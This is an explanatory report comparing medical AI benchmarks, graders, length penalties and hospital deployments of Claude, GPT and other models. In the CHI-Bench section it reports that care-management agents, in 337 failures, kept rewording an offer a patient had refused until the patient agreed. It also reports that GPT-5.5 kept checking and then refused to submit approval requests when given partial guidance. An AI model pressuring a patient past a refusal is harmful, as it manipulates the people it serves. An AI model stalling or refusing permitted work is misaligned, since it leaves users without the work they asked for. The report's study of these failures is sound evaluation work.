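Anthropic later adopted both benchmarks. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on HealthBench Professional, according to the table of contents, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 also covers the original HealthBench. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* page, which tracks published scores, lists 55.8% for Opus 4.8 and 66.0% for Claude Fable 5.

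Opus 4.8's score is 8.8 points higher than the one OpenAI reported for Opus 4.7. Part of that gap may be real progress, but different testers probably produced the two scores, and they may have used different reasoning settings or handled long conversations differently.

The InclusionMed Collaboration, an outside group, has since run 22 models under the same conditions (*InclusionMed*, 2026). It gave each model the 525 tasks eight times and used OpenAI's own grader and length adjustment. It also tried the original HealthBench but dropped it because the benchmark separated current models poorly. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the median of the ten models that did best across the collaboration's five benchmarks.

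| Expertise the task needs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Median of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.8 | 82.0 | 69.1 |
| Medical understanding | 62.7 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 61.0 | 62.4 | 58.7 |
| Clinical decision-making | 59.5 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 58.9 | 62.5 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 48.4 | 56.3 | 47.0 |

These figures imply an overall score of about 60 for Opus 5.5. Its lowest score was in medical calculation, the skill that MedCalc-Bench tests. This may be partly because the models answered through a plain connection, apparently without the Python interpreter that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5. The collaboration's five benchmarks together contain only 34 calculation tasks and 32 patient communication tasks, so the highest and lowest scores are the least reliable.

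The criteria on gathering information were the hardest for seven of the ten models. They give a model points for identifying a missing fact and asking for it. Weighted by points, Opus 5.5 met 71.7% of these criteria, compared with 84.2% of those on completeness.

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes another outside comparison, by researchers at NYU Langone. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all outperformed two specialised medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians.

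### Why 92.3% and a HealthBench score can't be ranked

The two tests that Anthropic cited and the two from OpenAI differ in nearly every respect:

| | MedCalc-Bench | MedAgentBench | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A patient note and a question | An instruction and a simulated record system | A conversation with a patient or professional | A clinician's conversation |
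| Output | A number, date or score | An answer, an order or both | A written reply | A written reply or document |
| Tools | None needed; Anthropic allowed Python | Functions for searching and adding to records | None supplied | None supplied; testers may add their own |
| Grader | A program | A program | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Who wrote the standard | Researchers, with GPT-4 and medical professionals | Researchers, including two physicians | OpenAI and 262 doctors | OpenAI and 190 doctors |
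| What a failure means | The answer differs from the key, which has many errors | Some part of the task was wrong, harmful or not | No pass mark; the reply loses points for omissions and errors | The same, with a further loss for length |

MedAgentBench counts completed tasks, while HealthBench counts points, so they can rank the same work in opposite orders. For example, two agents might each attempt ten tasks with three parts per task. The first agent gets two parts right in every task. The second gets everything right in six tasks and nothing right in the other four. Under MedAgentBench's rule, the first agent scores 0% and the second 60%. If each part earned equal points, the first would score 67% and the second 60%.

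The tests also differ in how difficult their makers tried to make them. OpenAI filled HealthBench Professional with cases that its models handled poorly. Specialists with unlimited time scored 43.7, but that doesn't mean they mishandle more than half of their patients. MedAgentBench gives the agent the codes and the dosing rule, and its makers didn't select tasks for difficulty in this way.

Scores on MedAgentBench and HealthBench can't be compared directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% on MedAgentBench in Actava's comparison and 55.8% on HealthBench Professional, and a difference in the model can't explain that 38-point gap. Opus 4.5's 92.3% on MedAgentBench therefore doesn't show that it was a better medical assistant than ChatGPT for Clinicians, which scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. Similar scores on the two benchmarks don't show similar abilities either. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.8%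 on HealthBench Consensus, close to Opus 4.5's MedAgentBench score, but it did so without using patient records.

### Can a model grade medical answers?

HealthBench uses an AI model to grade answers, so OpenAI tested the grader against 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether replies met criteria. The grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 score of 0.709. This measure gives equal weight to the grader's performance on criteria the physicians considered met and on those they considered unmet. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on about a tenth of the judgements and got 0.707.

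To interpret this number, consider a hypothetical example in which physicians decide that a set of replies meets 80 criteria and misses 20. The grader agrees on 72 of the 80 and on 10 of the 20. Its F1 score is 0.89 for the met criteria and 0.53 for the unmet ones, for an average of 0.71. It agrees with the physicians 82% of the time but marks half of the unmet criteria as met.

OpenAI replies that physicians disagree too, and that GPT-4.1 matches them about as often as they match each other, The Decoder reported. This is a good but partial answer, since no human grader would do much better, and hiring people to mark tens of thousands of criteria for every new model would be too expensive. Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over so many judgements.

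However, the check covered only 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations. These made up 15% of all the criteria in the Google study. The other 85% were each specific to one conversation and often required the grader to recognise a particular medical fact, so the agreement on general criteria may not carry over to them.

Systematic mistakes are more serious than random ones because they don't cancel out. One possible systematic mistake is self-preference, in which a model judge favours answers that resemble its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) investigates this in medicine, partly with 1,600 simulated consultations based on 200 scenarios, in which a model plays the doctor for four turns. HealthBench Professional could have the same bias, because GPT-5.4 graded the replies of GPT-5.4 and of a product built on it.

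Cruz and Rey-Blanco's results show that the score depends on the grader. Their system, which runs on Google's Gemini models, scored 62.7 when graded by GPT-5.4 and 65.9 when graded by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version scored 58.5 with GPT-5 as the grader and 66.0 with a Gemini grader. These gaps fit self-preference, but Gemini may simply grade every model more leniently. To find out which, a researcher would need to have both graders score answers from both OpenAI's and Google's models.

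Some outside scores come from yet another grader. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public implementation of the test, lists the small model GPT-4o mini as the default grader. A score from that set-up should carry a note when it appears beside OpenAI's own.

Anthropic's two benchmarks avoid this problem because they are graded by programs, which produce the same result every time and have no bias toward any company. But the program for MedCalc-Bench uses a faulty answer key, and the one for MedAgentBench fails an agent for a formatting error. Programs can also check only answers that can be reduced to a number or a field in an order, which excludes most of what a patient would ask. For open questions, the practical alternative to a model grader is a panel of physicians, though it may be best to have physicians check a sample of the grader's decisions on each new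 model.

### Does the test reward length?

The original HealthBench had no penalty for long replies, so a model could raise its score by saying more. HealthBench Professional adds one, which is reasonable because doctors have little time and may miss a warning late in a long reply. But the exact size of the penalty is a choice, and it can determine which company's model ranks first.

*InclusionMed* gives some evidence of this. Before the adjustment, Opus 5.5 met a larger share of the criteria, weighted by points, than GPT-6 Astra in the three most common categories: medical accuracy (77.4% against 75.6%), completeness (84.2% against 73.9%) and clinical actionability, meaning whether the reader can act on the advice (86.2% against 75.7%). After it, Astra was ahead in all six kinds of expertise in the table above. The most likely explanation is that Opus 5.5 wrote longer replies and the adjustment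 lowered its scores for them, though the two sets of figures also weight the criteria differently.

OpenAI's rule lowers a score by four points for 1,360 extra characters, about the gap between the two models in clinical decision-making. A hospital that wants thorough written summaries might reasonably prefer the model that scores lower under this rule, while Astra is the better choice for one that wants short answers at the bedside.

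Developers can also tune their systems to the scoring rule. Cruz and Rey-Blanco set their system a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters per response, with a limit of 4,000, and chose which specialist modules to add based on where it lost the most points on the benchmark. The system scored 62.7, which is 3.7 points above ChatGPT for Clinicians, a lead they call "directional rather than decisive". Since they tuned it on the same 525 tasks, its score on new tasks would probably be lower.

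### Developers who choose their own tests

OpenAI designed HealthBench, supplied the grader and published the comparisons in which its own products won. The benchmark's overlap with OpenAI's training may be a bigger concern. OpenAI wrote in January that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback "has directly informed model training". It describes the group behind HealthBench in almost the same way. By the summer the number of reviews had passed 700,000, and *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explained that OpenAI turns this feedback into rubrics. Even if OpenAI never trained on the test conversations, its models have learned what these physicians prefer in an answer, which gives them an advantage over Claude and Gemini.

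Several facts answer part of this criticism. Doctors wrote the criteria, and the data are public, so anyone can inspect the rubrics and rerun the test. OpenAI also published poor results for its own models, including GPT-4o's 0.0% on HealthBench Hard. For HealthBench Professional, physicians rated the difficulty of cases by how OpenAI's models had performed. Selecting difficult cases may therefore even put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because a competitor's model could handle some of them easily.

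In the outside rerun reported in *InclusionMed*, an OpenAI model had the highest score in every kind of expertise, so OpenAI's lead doesn't depend on OpenAI running the test. It could still depend on OpenAI's grader and length rule, which the collaboration kept. OpenAI continues to use the benchmark in its product announcements, reporting in *Health in ChatGPT* that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. These objections apply less to comparisons between two OpenAI models, because both had the same advantages.

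Anthropic deserves credit for citing two tests that outside researchers built. But it chose which tests to report, ran them itself, and compared Opus 4.5 only with other Claude models. Its honesty evaluations have the same conflict of interest as HealthBench, since Anthropic wrote some of the questions and its own models graded the answers.

Anthropic's launch included a feature that explains health records to patients, but neither MedCalc-Bench nor MedAgentBench includes a conversation with a patient. HealthBench had been public since the previous year and would have covered at least part of that use. The announcement doesn't make clear why Anthropic left it out. Possible reasons are that a rival made it, that Opus 4.5 did less well on it, or that Anthropic wanted to emphasise agents.

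OpenAI's testing had the opposite gap. The company was selling hospitals a tool for discharge summaries and prior authorization, but it supported the tool with HealthBench, which tests written replies and never has the model open a patient's record. OpenMFM notes that HealthBench Professional, released three months later, doesn't cover work inside record systems either.

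## Harder tests run by outside researchers

In 2026, researchers outside the large AI companies built longer tests of medical work and ran several companies' models on them under the same conditions. The main tests don't include Opus 4.5, probably because Anthropic had already replaced it when they appeared, so this section uses the results of its successors, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 5.5. Opus 4.5 would probably have scored about the same or lower, though newer models don't always score higher.

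### PhysicianBench

A primary care doctor at Stanford can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist reads the record and replies with advice. Liu and colleagues turned 100 of these consultations into tasks for an agent and published them in May 2026 as PhysicianBench.

In a typical task, the agent has to review the patient's history, decide whether the treatment is right, place any orders and write a management plan. This takes about 27 tool calls on average, while most MedAgentBench tasks take one or two. The records also contain doctors' notes, which MedAgentBench's records do not. When the agent prescribes a drug, the order goes into a working copy of the record, and a program later checks that it is there.

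The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints. *InclusionMed* counts 103 for finding the right data, 356 for clinical reasoning, 112 for placing orders and 99 for written notes. Programs grade some checkpoints, and a model grades most of the reasoning and writing. An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes all of that task's checkpoints, which average about seven per task.

Liu and colleagues ran twelve models three times each, all with the same simple agent program. The table shows seven of them.

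| Model | Tasks completed per run | Tasks completed in all three runs | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% | 22.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |

In Actava's comparison on MedAgentBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored within seven points of each other, with Gemini first, but on this test they are 40 points apart and Gemini is last. Opus 4.5's score of 92.3% on MedAgentBench is therefore weak evidence of how it would have handled a full consultation.

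GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three runs. If it had the same 46.3% chance on every task, that figure would be only about 10% (0.463³), so it must be reliable on some tasks and almost always fail on others. This makes the result more encouraging than it looks, because a hospital that could tell these tasks apart in advance could use the agent only where it is dependable, but the study doesn't offer a way to do that.

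These figures have no human score for comparison, because nobody has measured how often a second specialist, given the same record and tools, would pass every checkpoint. The reference answers start from advice a specialist actually gave, and eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. But doctors differ over follow-up tests and monitoring plans, so a second specialist's pass rate could be well below 100%.

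### Why the agents failed

Liu and colleagues call clinical reasoning the main bottleneck because it accounts for about half of all failed checkpoints. However, it also accounts for 53% of all checkpoints, so the agents failed at reasoning about as often as they would if all four kinds of checkpoint were equally hard. Opus 4.6 was weakest at documentation, which makes up 15% of the checkpoints but 22% of the model's failures.

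Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they reached the right one but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to place an order, they had usually described it correctly in the note, so a doctor who read the note might assume the order had been placed.

Several mistakes combined in one of Opus 4.6's failures. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because her steroid eye drops and opioid use had suppressed the pituitary signal that stimulates them. Opus 4.6 wrongly attributed the problem to disease in the adrenals themselves, based on her high level of renin, a hormone involved in blood pressure. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need, which can lower potassium and raise blood pressure that, in her case, was already high.

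Opus 4.6 had evidence against its diagnosis. Its search had returned an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, and aldosterone is usually low when the adrenals themselves fail. The patient was also taking valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that raises renin. The plan called for an urgent cardiology referral as well, but Opus 4.6 never ordered it.

GPT-5.5's lead seems to come from thoroughness more than knowledge. It made about two-thirds more tool calls than Opus 4.6 and more often reported the record's contents accurately. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient wasn't taking a stomach-acid drug although the record listed one, pantoprazole. Opus 4.6 did better on eight tasks, where GPT-5.5 made the same kinds of mistakes.

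### How errors compound

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose that each step of a job succeeds 92.3% of the time, like Opus 4.5's tasks on MedAgentBench, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting every step right is then:

- five steps: 0.923⁵ = 67%
- ten steps: 0.923¹⁰ = 45%
- 27 steps: 0.923²⁷ = 11%

An agent that looks nearly finished as a product on single tasks would fail more than half of all ten-step jobs.

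The independence assumption is rough, as results from November 2026 show. When *InclusionMed* tested Opus 5.5 on PhysicianBench, the model failed about 75 of the 670 checkpoints, a success rate of 88.8%. If the 6.7 checkpoints per task were independent, it should have completed about 45% of the tasks (0.888⁶·⁷), but it completed 61%.

The difference arises because failures cluster. Opus 5.5's 75 failures fell in only 39 tasks, an average of nearly two each. An agent that gets the diagnosis wrong will usually get the prescription and the note wrong too, as Opus 4.6 did in the adrenal case, so one mistake accounts for several failures and more tasks have none. Agents can also notice and correct a mistake, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

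If Opus 4.6 had passed each checkpoint 92.3% of the time, the formula predicts it would have completed 58% of the PhysicianBench tasks, and clustering should have raised that figure. It completed 31.7%. Length alone can't explain the gap, so the individual steps must be harder. The prompt for MedAgentBench's potassium task supplies the dosing rule and the drug code, whereas in one PhysicianBench task the agent has to decide whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat and a low risk of stroke needs a blood thinner. Medical tasks with more steps usually also require more judgement, so a score on short tasks overstates performance on long ones for both reasons.

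### InclusionMed

The InclusionMed Collaboration reviewed 388 medical benchmarks and shortlisted eight that it could rerun, not including MedCalc-Bench or MedAgentBench. It then dropped four of the eight. Three were tests of medical knowledge on which the three best models all scored at least 85, which the group treats as saturation. The fourth was the original HealthBench, on which the scores of eight models of very different strength had a standard deviation of at most four points.

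That left four public tests, to which the group added one of its own:

- HealthBench Professional
- PhysicianBench
- CHI-Bench, which covers insurance approvals and care management
- 22 computing tasks from medical research
- DxFiles, a private set of 312 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which the model must name the main diagnosis and make no unsupported diagnostic claims

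The index is the plain average of the five scores. The 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1. The top five were:

| Model | Index | Average of HealthBench Professional and DxFiles | PhysicianBench | CHI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 54.2 | 59 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 61 | 22.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 62 | 25.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 58.7 | 46 | 16.0 |
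| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 58.3 | 40 | 14.2 |

The first three models are effectively tied. Each has only one PhysicianBench run, which alone gives the index a standard error of about one point, five times the gap between Argon and Opus 5.5. The two Claude models differ far more in price than in score, with Fable 5.1 costing an estimated $4.12 per task and Opus 5.5 $1.68.

OpenAI's models led on the two tests of written answers and trailed on the tests where an agent has to act. This may reflect a real difference in strengths, but OpenAI models also graded both tests of written answers (GPT-6.1 Sol graded DxFiles), so the scores may be somewhat biased toward OpenAI's models.

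Medical calculation was Opus 5.5's weakest area on HealthBench Professional, and it had the lowest median score of the six kinds of expertise among the ten best models. Qwen3.8 Max scored only 27.6. These are rubric scores, not the percentage of calculations a model got right, but nearly a year after Anthropic's launch, hospitals still could not leave medical calculation to a chatbot.

### Prior authorization and other office work

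CHI-Bench is the part of InclusionMed closest to what Anthropic advertised, and every leading model scored lowest on it. Chen, Metelski and colleagues built it around 75 cases of American health administration (*χ-Bench*, 2026). Many of these researchers work for Actava, the company behind Cura 1T. Clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins helped write the agent's handbook, which contains 1,290 documents of insurance rules, medical policies and office procedures.

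A third of the cases concern prior authorization from the provider's side. The agent checks whether the insurer requires approval, gathers evidence from the chart, submits the request and deals with the response. In another third, the agent works for the insurer. It checks the request against the policy, takes it through a nurse's and a physician's review, and issues a decision. The remaining cases concern care management, in which a nurse calls a patient with long-term health problems, asks about their needs and writes a care plan. A second model plays the patient.

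The agent works through 87 tools that stand in for 20 office programs. It can't withdraw a request after submitting it. To pass, it must satisfy both a program that checks the final records and a model grader that judges the documents.

| Model | Requesting approval | Reviewing requests | Care management | Overall | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 18.7% |
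| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 26.2% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 24.4% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 1.3% |

The column on reviewing requests matters most for Claude for Healthcare because it is closest to the prior-authorization work that Anthropic described. Opus 4.6 got 41.3% of these cases right, and it was consistent, getting 40% of them right in all three runs. Its successor, Opus 4.7, got 17.3% right.

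Anthropic's version of the job is easier in one important way, since a human reviewer makes the decision. In CHI-Bench, the agent plays every role and gets no credit for a good draft that is missing one form. An agent that fails most of these cases might still save a reviewer time if its mistakes are easy to spot.

Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failures and attributed 35% to errors in medical or protocol judgement, often when the agent had seen the relevant evidence but applied the rule wrongly. In another 23%, the agent never took a required final step, such as submitting the request. Invented facts caused under 1%. In 337 failures, a patient refused an offer and a care-management agent kept rewording it until the patient agreed. An office that measured only completed cases would count these as successes because the cases moved forward.

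Two further experiments are relevant to how an office would use such an agent. In the first, the agent received all 25 cases of one kind in a single session, like a clerk with a queue. Opus 4.7's score fell from 24.0% to 8.0% on requesting approval and from 32.0% to 2.7% on care management. Agents in these sessions typically had 21 cases open at once and finished few of them. In the second, one copy of GPT-5.5 acted for the provider and another for the insurer. They completed none of the 23 cases correctly, although GPT-5.5 had completed 30.4% of the same cases alone. Most cases stalled before the insurer's medical director reached a decision. If providers and insurers both automate this work, testing each side separately will miss such failures.

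Without the handbook's chapters on office procedure, GPT-5.5's score on reviewing requests fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. But on requesting approval, it did slightly better with no handbook than with part of it, because partial guidance led it to keep checking and then refuse to submit.

Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the table implies. The model grader was also a Claude model, and when the researchers regraded the same work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Opus 4.6 dropped from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. The benchmark also has only 75 cases, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. That the scores are low is a firmer finding than their order, since both graders gave low scores. The benchmark has no full human baseline, but a person worked through every case with the handbook, taking 21 steps on average.

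#### The same work through a screen

CHI-Bench gives the agent clean software tools, which many insurers' systems don't have. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents that look at screenshots, click and type. They watched hospital staff work for more than 100 hours, then built a simulated record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service, and wrote 135 tasks with practising administrators.

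Opus 4.6 did best here too when it used Anthropic's own computer-use software. It completed 36.3% of the tasks overall, including 38.3% of those on prior authorization and 73.3% of the simpler orders for medical equipment. It completed 25.0% of the tasks on denied claims; claims appeals were another use Anthropic advertised. In the researchers' standard agent program, the same model completed only 20 of the 135 tasks (15%). The software around a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model, so a hospital should test the whole product it plans to buy.

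Agents did much better on individual steps than on whole tasks. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use software passed 82.8% of the checks within tasks, the highest share of any agent, but completed only 27% of the tasks. Tasks had between 12 and 13 checks on average, so it would have completed about 9% if its errors had been independent. It completed more because its errors again clustered in the same tasks. Bedi and colleagues found that agents often avoided downloading and uploading files, and forgot details from the patient's record by the time they reached the insurer's form.

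### Broader rankings

*Medmarks*, which compares models from late 2025, is the closest in time to Anthropic's launch. It ran 61 of them on 30 public benchmarks, most of which test question answering rather than work in a record system. The Claude model in its top tables is Sonnet 4.5, which is smaller than Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 came fourth on tasks with a checkable answer, behind Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and sixth of twelve on open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 came first.

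The gaps on the checkable tasks were small. *Medmarks* ranks models by how often they beat the others, and Sonnet 4.5 had a win rate of 62.6% against Gemini's 66.3%. On open-ended tasks, Sonnet 4.5 trailed GPT-5.2 by 14 points. Opus 4.5 would probably have placed somewhat higher than Sonnet, but these results don't suggest that Claude had a clear medical lead over its rivals in January 2026.

By the end of the year, Claude led one ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*. Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 58 at maximum effort and 56 one setting lower, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 54. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* that an earlier Claude model ranked first when Artificial Analysis introduced its indices for six industries.

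Only half of the index's score comes from tests specific to health, which is less than its name suggests. Health questions from AA-Omniscience make up 35% of the score, with 25 points for correct answers and 10 for not guessing, and a test on medical records makes up another 15%. The other half comes from tests of office work, software tools and reasoning. Artificial Analysis chose them to match tasks in American job descriptions. That is a reasonable way to predict general usefulness in a clinic, but a model could lead the index without being the best at medicine.

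The records test is the most relevant part for an insurer. The company Wisedocs designed it around the kind of medical files that claims staff review, which are fragmented across many providers and may run to several hundred pages. The task resembles the evidence-gathering for appeals that Anthropic described. Even the best models fail more than half of the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both at 41.7%.

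### What changed between May and November 2026

PhysicianBench and CHI-Bench appeared in May, and InclusionMed reran them in November with newer models. The table shows each company's best published result at both times.

| Company | PhysicianBench, May | PhysicianBench, November | CHI-Bench, May | CHI-Bench, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31.7% | 62% | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| OpenAI | 46.3% | 46% | 20.9% | 16.0% |
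| Google | 6.0% | 59% | 12.4% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek | 18.7% | 55% | 14.2% | 21.3% |

On PhysicianBench, Anthropic's best score nearly doubled in six months, and Google's rose from almost zero to just below Anthropic's. OpenAI's score didn't change, so its models went from a clear lead to well behind. Both gains are far larger than the margin of error, which is about ten points for a single run of 100 tasks. The group used the benchmark's own agent program and the same reasoning effort setting as in May.

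Some of the gain may come from training on these or similar tasks. The tasks and grading code have been public since May, and Actava raised its model's MedAgentBench score by 12 points by training it on similar orders. There is no evidence that Anthropic or Google trained on PhysicianBench tasks, but outsiders can't rule it out. The models still had trouble placing orders. The ten best failed a median of 17.4% of the checkpoints on orders, compared with 12.8% on reasoning and 4.9% on finding data.

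On CHI-Bench, companies with weaker models caught up, but the top score didn't rise. Grok 4.3, which both groups tested, scored 5.8% in November, the same as its best result in May, so a stricter set-up in November probably doesn't explain why the top score didn't rise. With so few cases, chance could still hide an improvement of several points, but not one close to the jump on PhysicianBench.

AI companies may have had little administrative work of this kind to train on, since insurers' systems are closed to outsiders. Bedi and colleagues found some support for this when they trained Qwen 3.5, a small open model, on 100 of their own tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 40% of them, 23 points more than before training and 14 points more than Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. Its lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to only five tasks, and may not carry over to an insurer whose portal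 looks different, because Qwen had already practised with the forms and websites used in the test.

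## Evidence from real clinical use

Benchmarks only grade a model's answers, but in a hospital someone still has to read the answer, decide whether to trust it and treat a patient. Researchers have studied these later steps much less than benchmark scores, and most of the published studies are of models other than Claude.

### What Claude's customers report

On launch day, Buntz reported that 85% of Claude users at Banner Health, a nonprofit with 33 hospitals, were working faster and more accurately. The figure comes from a survey described in Anthropic's customer story *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*, in which 85% of respondents reported significant time savings and better accuracy. The respondents use BannerWise, Banner's internal AI platform, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The customer story doesn't include the number of respondents, a comparison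 group or any data on patients' health.

Many of the respondents may not have been clinicians, and their answers would count as much as those of clinicians. Banner offers the platform to more than 55,000 employees, who use it mainly to analyse documents (32% of usage), create content (20%) and write software (16%).

The clinical part of the project looks useful. Banner's cancer specialists sometimes receive referrals with 300 pages of records, and Claude drafts a summary of the patient's history. Before the project, these doctors did 20% of their documentation between 6 pm and 6 am. The pilot processed over 1,400 notes, and Banner could have measured that percentage again afterward, but the story gives only the earlier figure. It also quotes Gary Walker, the head of radiation oncology, who found that new scribes produced better summaries within days than their predecessors had after months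 or years.

Elation Health, which sells a record system to primary care practices, originally ran its chart-summary feature on another company's model, and doctors waited a median of 26 seconds for the first results. After Elation switched to Claude Haiku 4.5, the wait fell by 61%, to about ten seconds (Anthropic's *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude*). This before-and-after comparison is between two AI models, so it doesn't show whether doctors with the feature prepare faster or better than doctors who read the chart themselves. Elation's chief executive also reports higher accuracy on chart-based tasks, but gives no figure.

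Both of these clinical tools run on smaller models than Opus 4.5, the model whose scores Anthropic advertised. The smaller models scored lower than Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own tests on MedCalc-Bench. Elation does use Opus 4.5, but to help its engineers write code.

Other customer stories focus on speed. Carta Healthcare, which extracts data from medical records, reports a 66% cut in processing time (Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude*). Anthropic reports that League, another health customer, cut its security reviews of suppliers from several weeks to 15 minutes. Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Healthcare that healthcare has "basically no room for error", but the Banner and Elation stories don't include an error rate.

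Independent studies of Claude in hospitals or clinics are hard to find. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, points out that live deployments of any large language model are still fairly rare in the literature. Yuksel describes one at a European university hospital, where 1,028 staff had 14,910 conversations in five months with an assistant based on Qwen3, an open Chinese model. These figures are good evidence that clinicians will use such a tool, but they don't show whether its answers were right.

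### Time saved, as reported and as measured

Banner's survey is less convincing because studies of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, suggest that people can't judge how much time software saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 252 physicians, of whom 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, almost the same percentage as in Banner's survey. But overall, the physicians who perceived a saving were no more likely than the others to have one in the measured data.

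The scribes saved some time. Each increase of ten percentage points in how often a physician used the scribe was associated with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour. If that relationship holds throughout, a physician who went from never using the scribe to always using it would save about five minutes per scheduled hour.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a similar gap between measured and reported time savings in one medical group. The record system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most doctors surveyed reported saving hours of after-hours work each week. The two measures cover somewhat different work. The survey also included everyone, while the measured figure covers only heavy users, who would presumably save the most.

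The benefit also depends on the product, so one scribe's results may not apply to another. Deans (2026), in *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*, cites a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians. One reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, and the other made no statistically significant difference.

The closest parallel to Banner's oncology project is at the Mayo Clinic, where a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o emails radiation oncology staff a summary of each patient they will see that day. *The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the system's 110 users after a month, to which 55 replied. Of these, 27% estimated that they saved at least ten minutes a day, about half estimated less than ten minutes, and 22% saw no saving.

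Holmes and colleagues report the response rate, so readers can see how much the result depends on who answered. Among respondents, 78% reported saving some time, but the true share would be 39% if nobody who ignored the survey saved any. Banner's 85% could overstate the true share in the same way, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much without a response rate.

Some Mayo staff also wrote that the summaries could be wrong or leave out critical information. A doctor who has to check a summary against the chart may lose the time it saved, which could explain why 42% disagreed that the tool reduced the time they spent reviewing charts or preparing rounds.

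### Fewer errors in the notes, but no clear gain for patients

The best evidence on how AI advice affects patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and work without a doctor beside them. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, which checks them for mistakes. A green signal means it found no concerns. Yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

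*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. OpenAI cited the study when it launched its hospital product.

Korom and colleagues also report that it took 18.1 visits to prevent one diagnostic error and 13.9 to prevent one treatment error. These figures and the percentages together imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. Both are large improvements for a tool that costs a few cents per patient, though the clinicians still made many mistakes.

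Nearly all of the 18 researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so both the buyer and the seller had an interest in the result. The raters also judged the care from the notes. If AI Consult prompted a clinician to write down a question she would have asked anyway, the notes would look better even though the patient's care was the same.

Among patients who took follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

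*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, with patients' health as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

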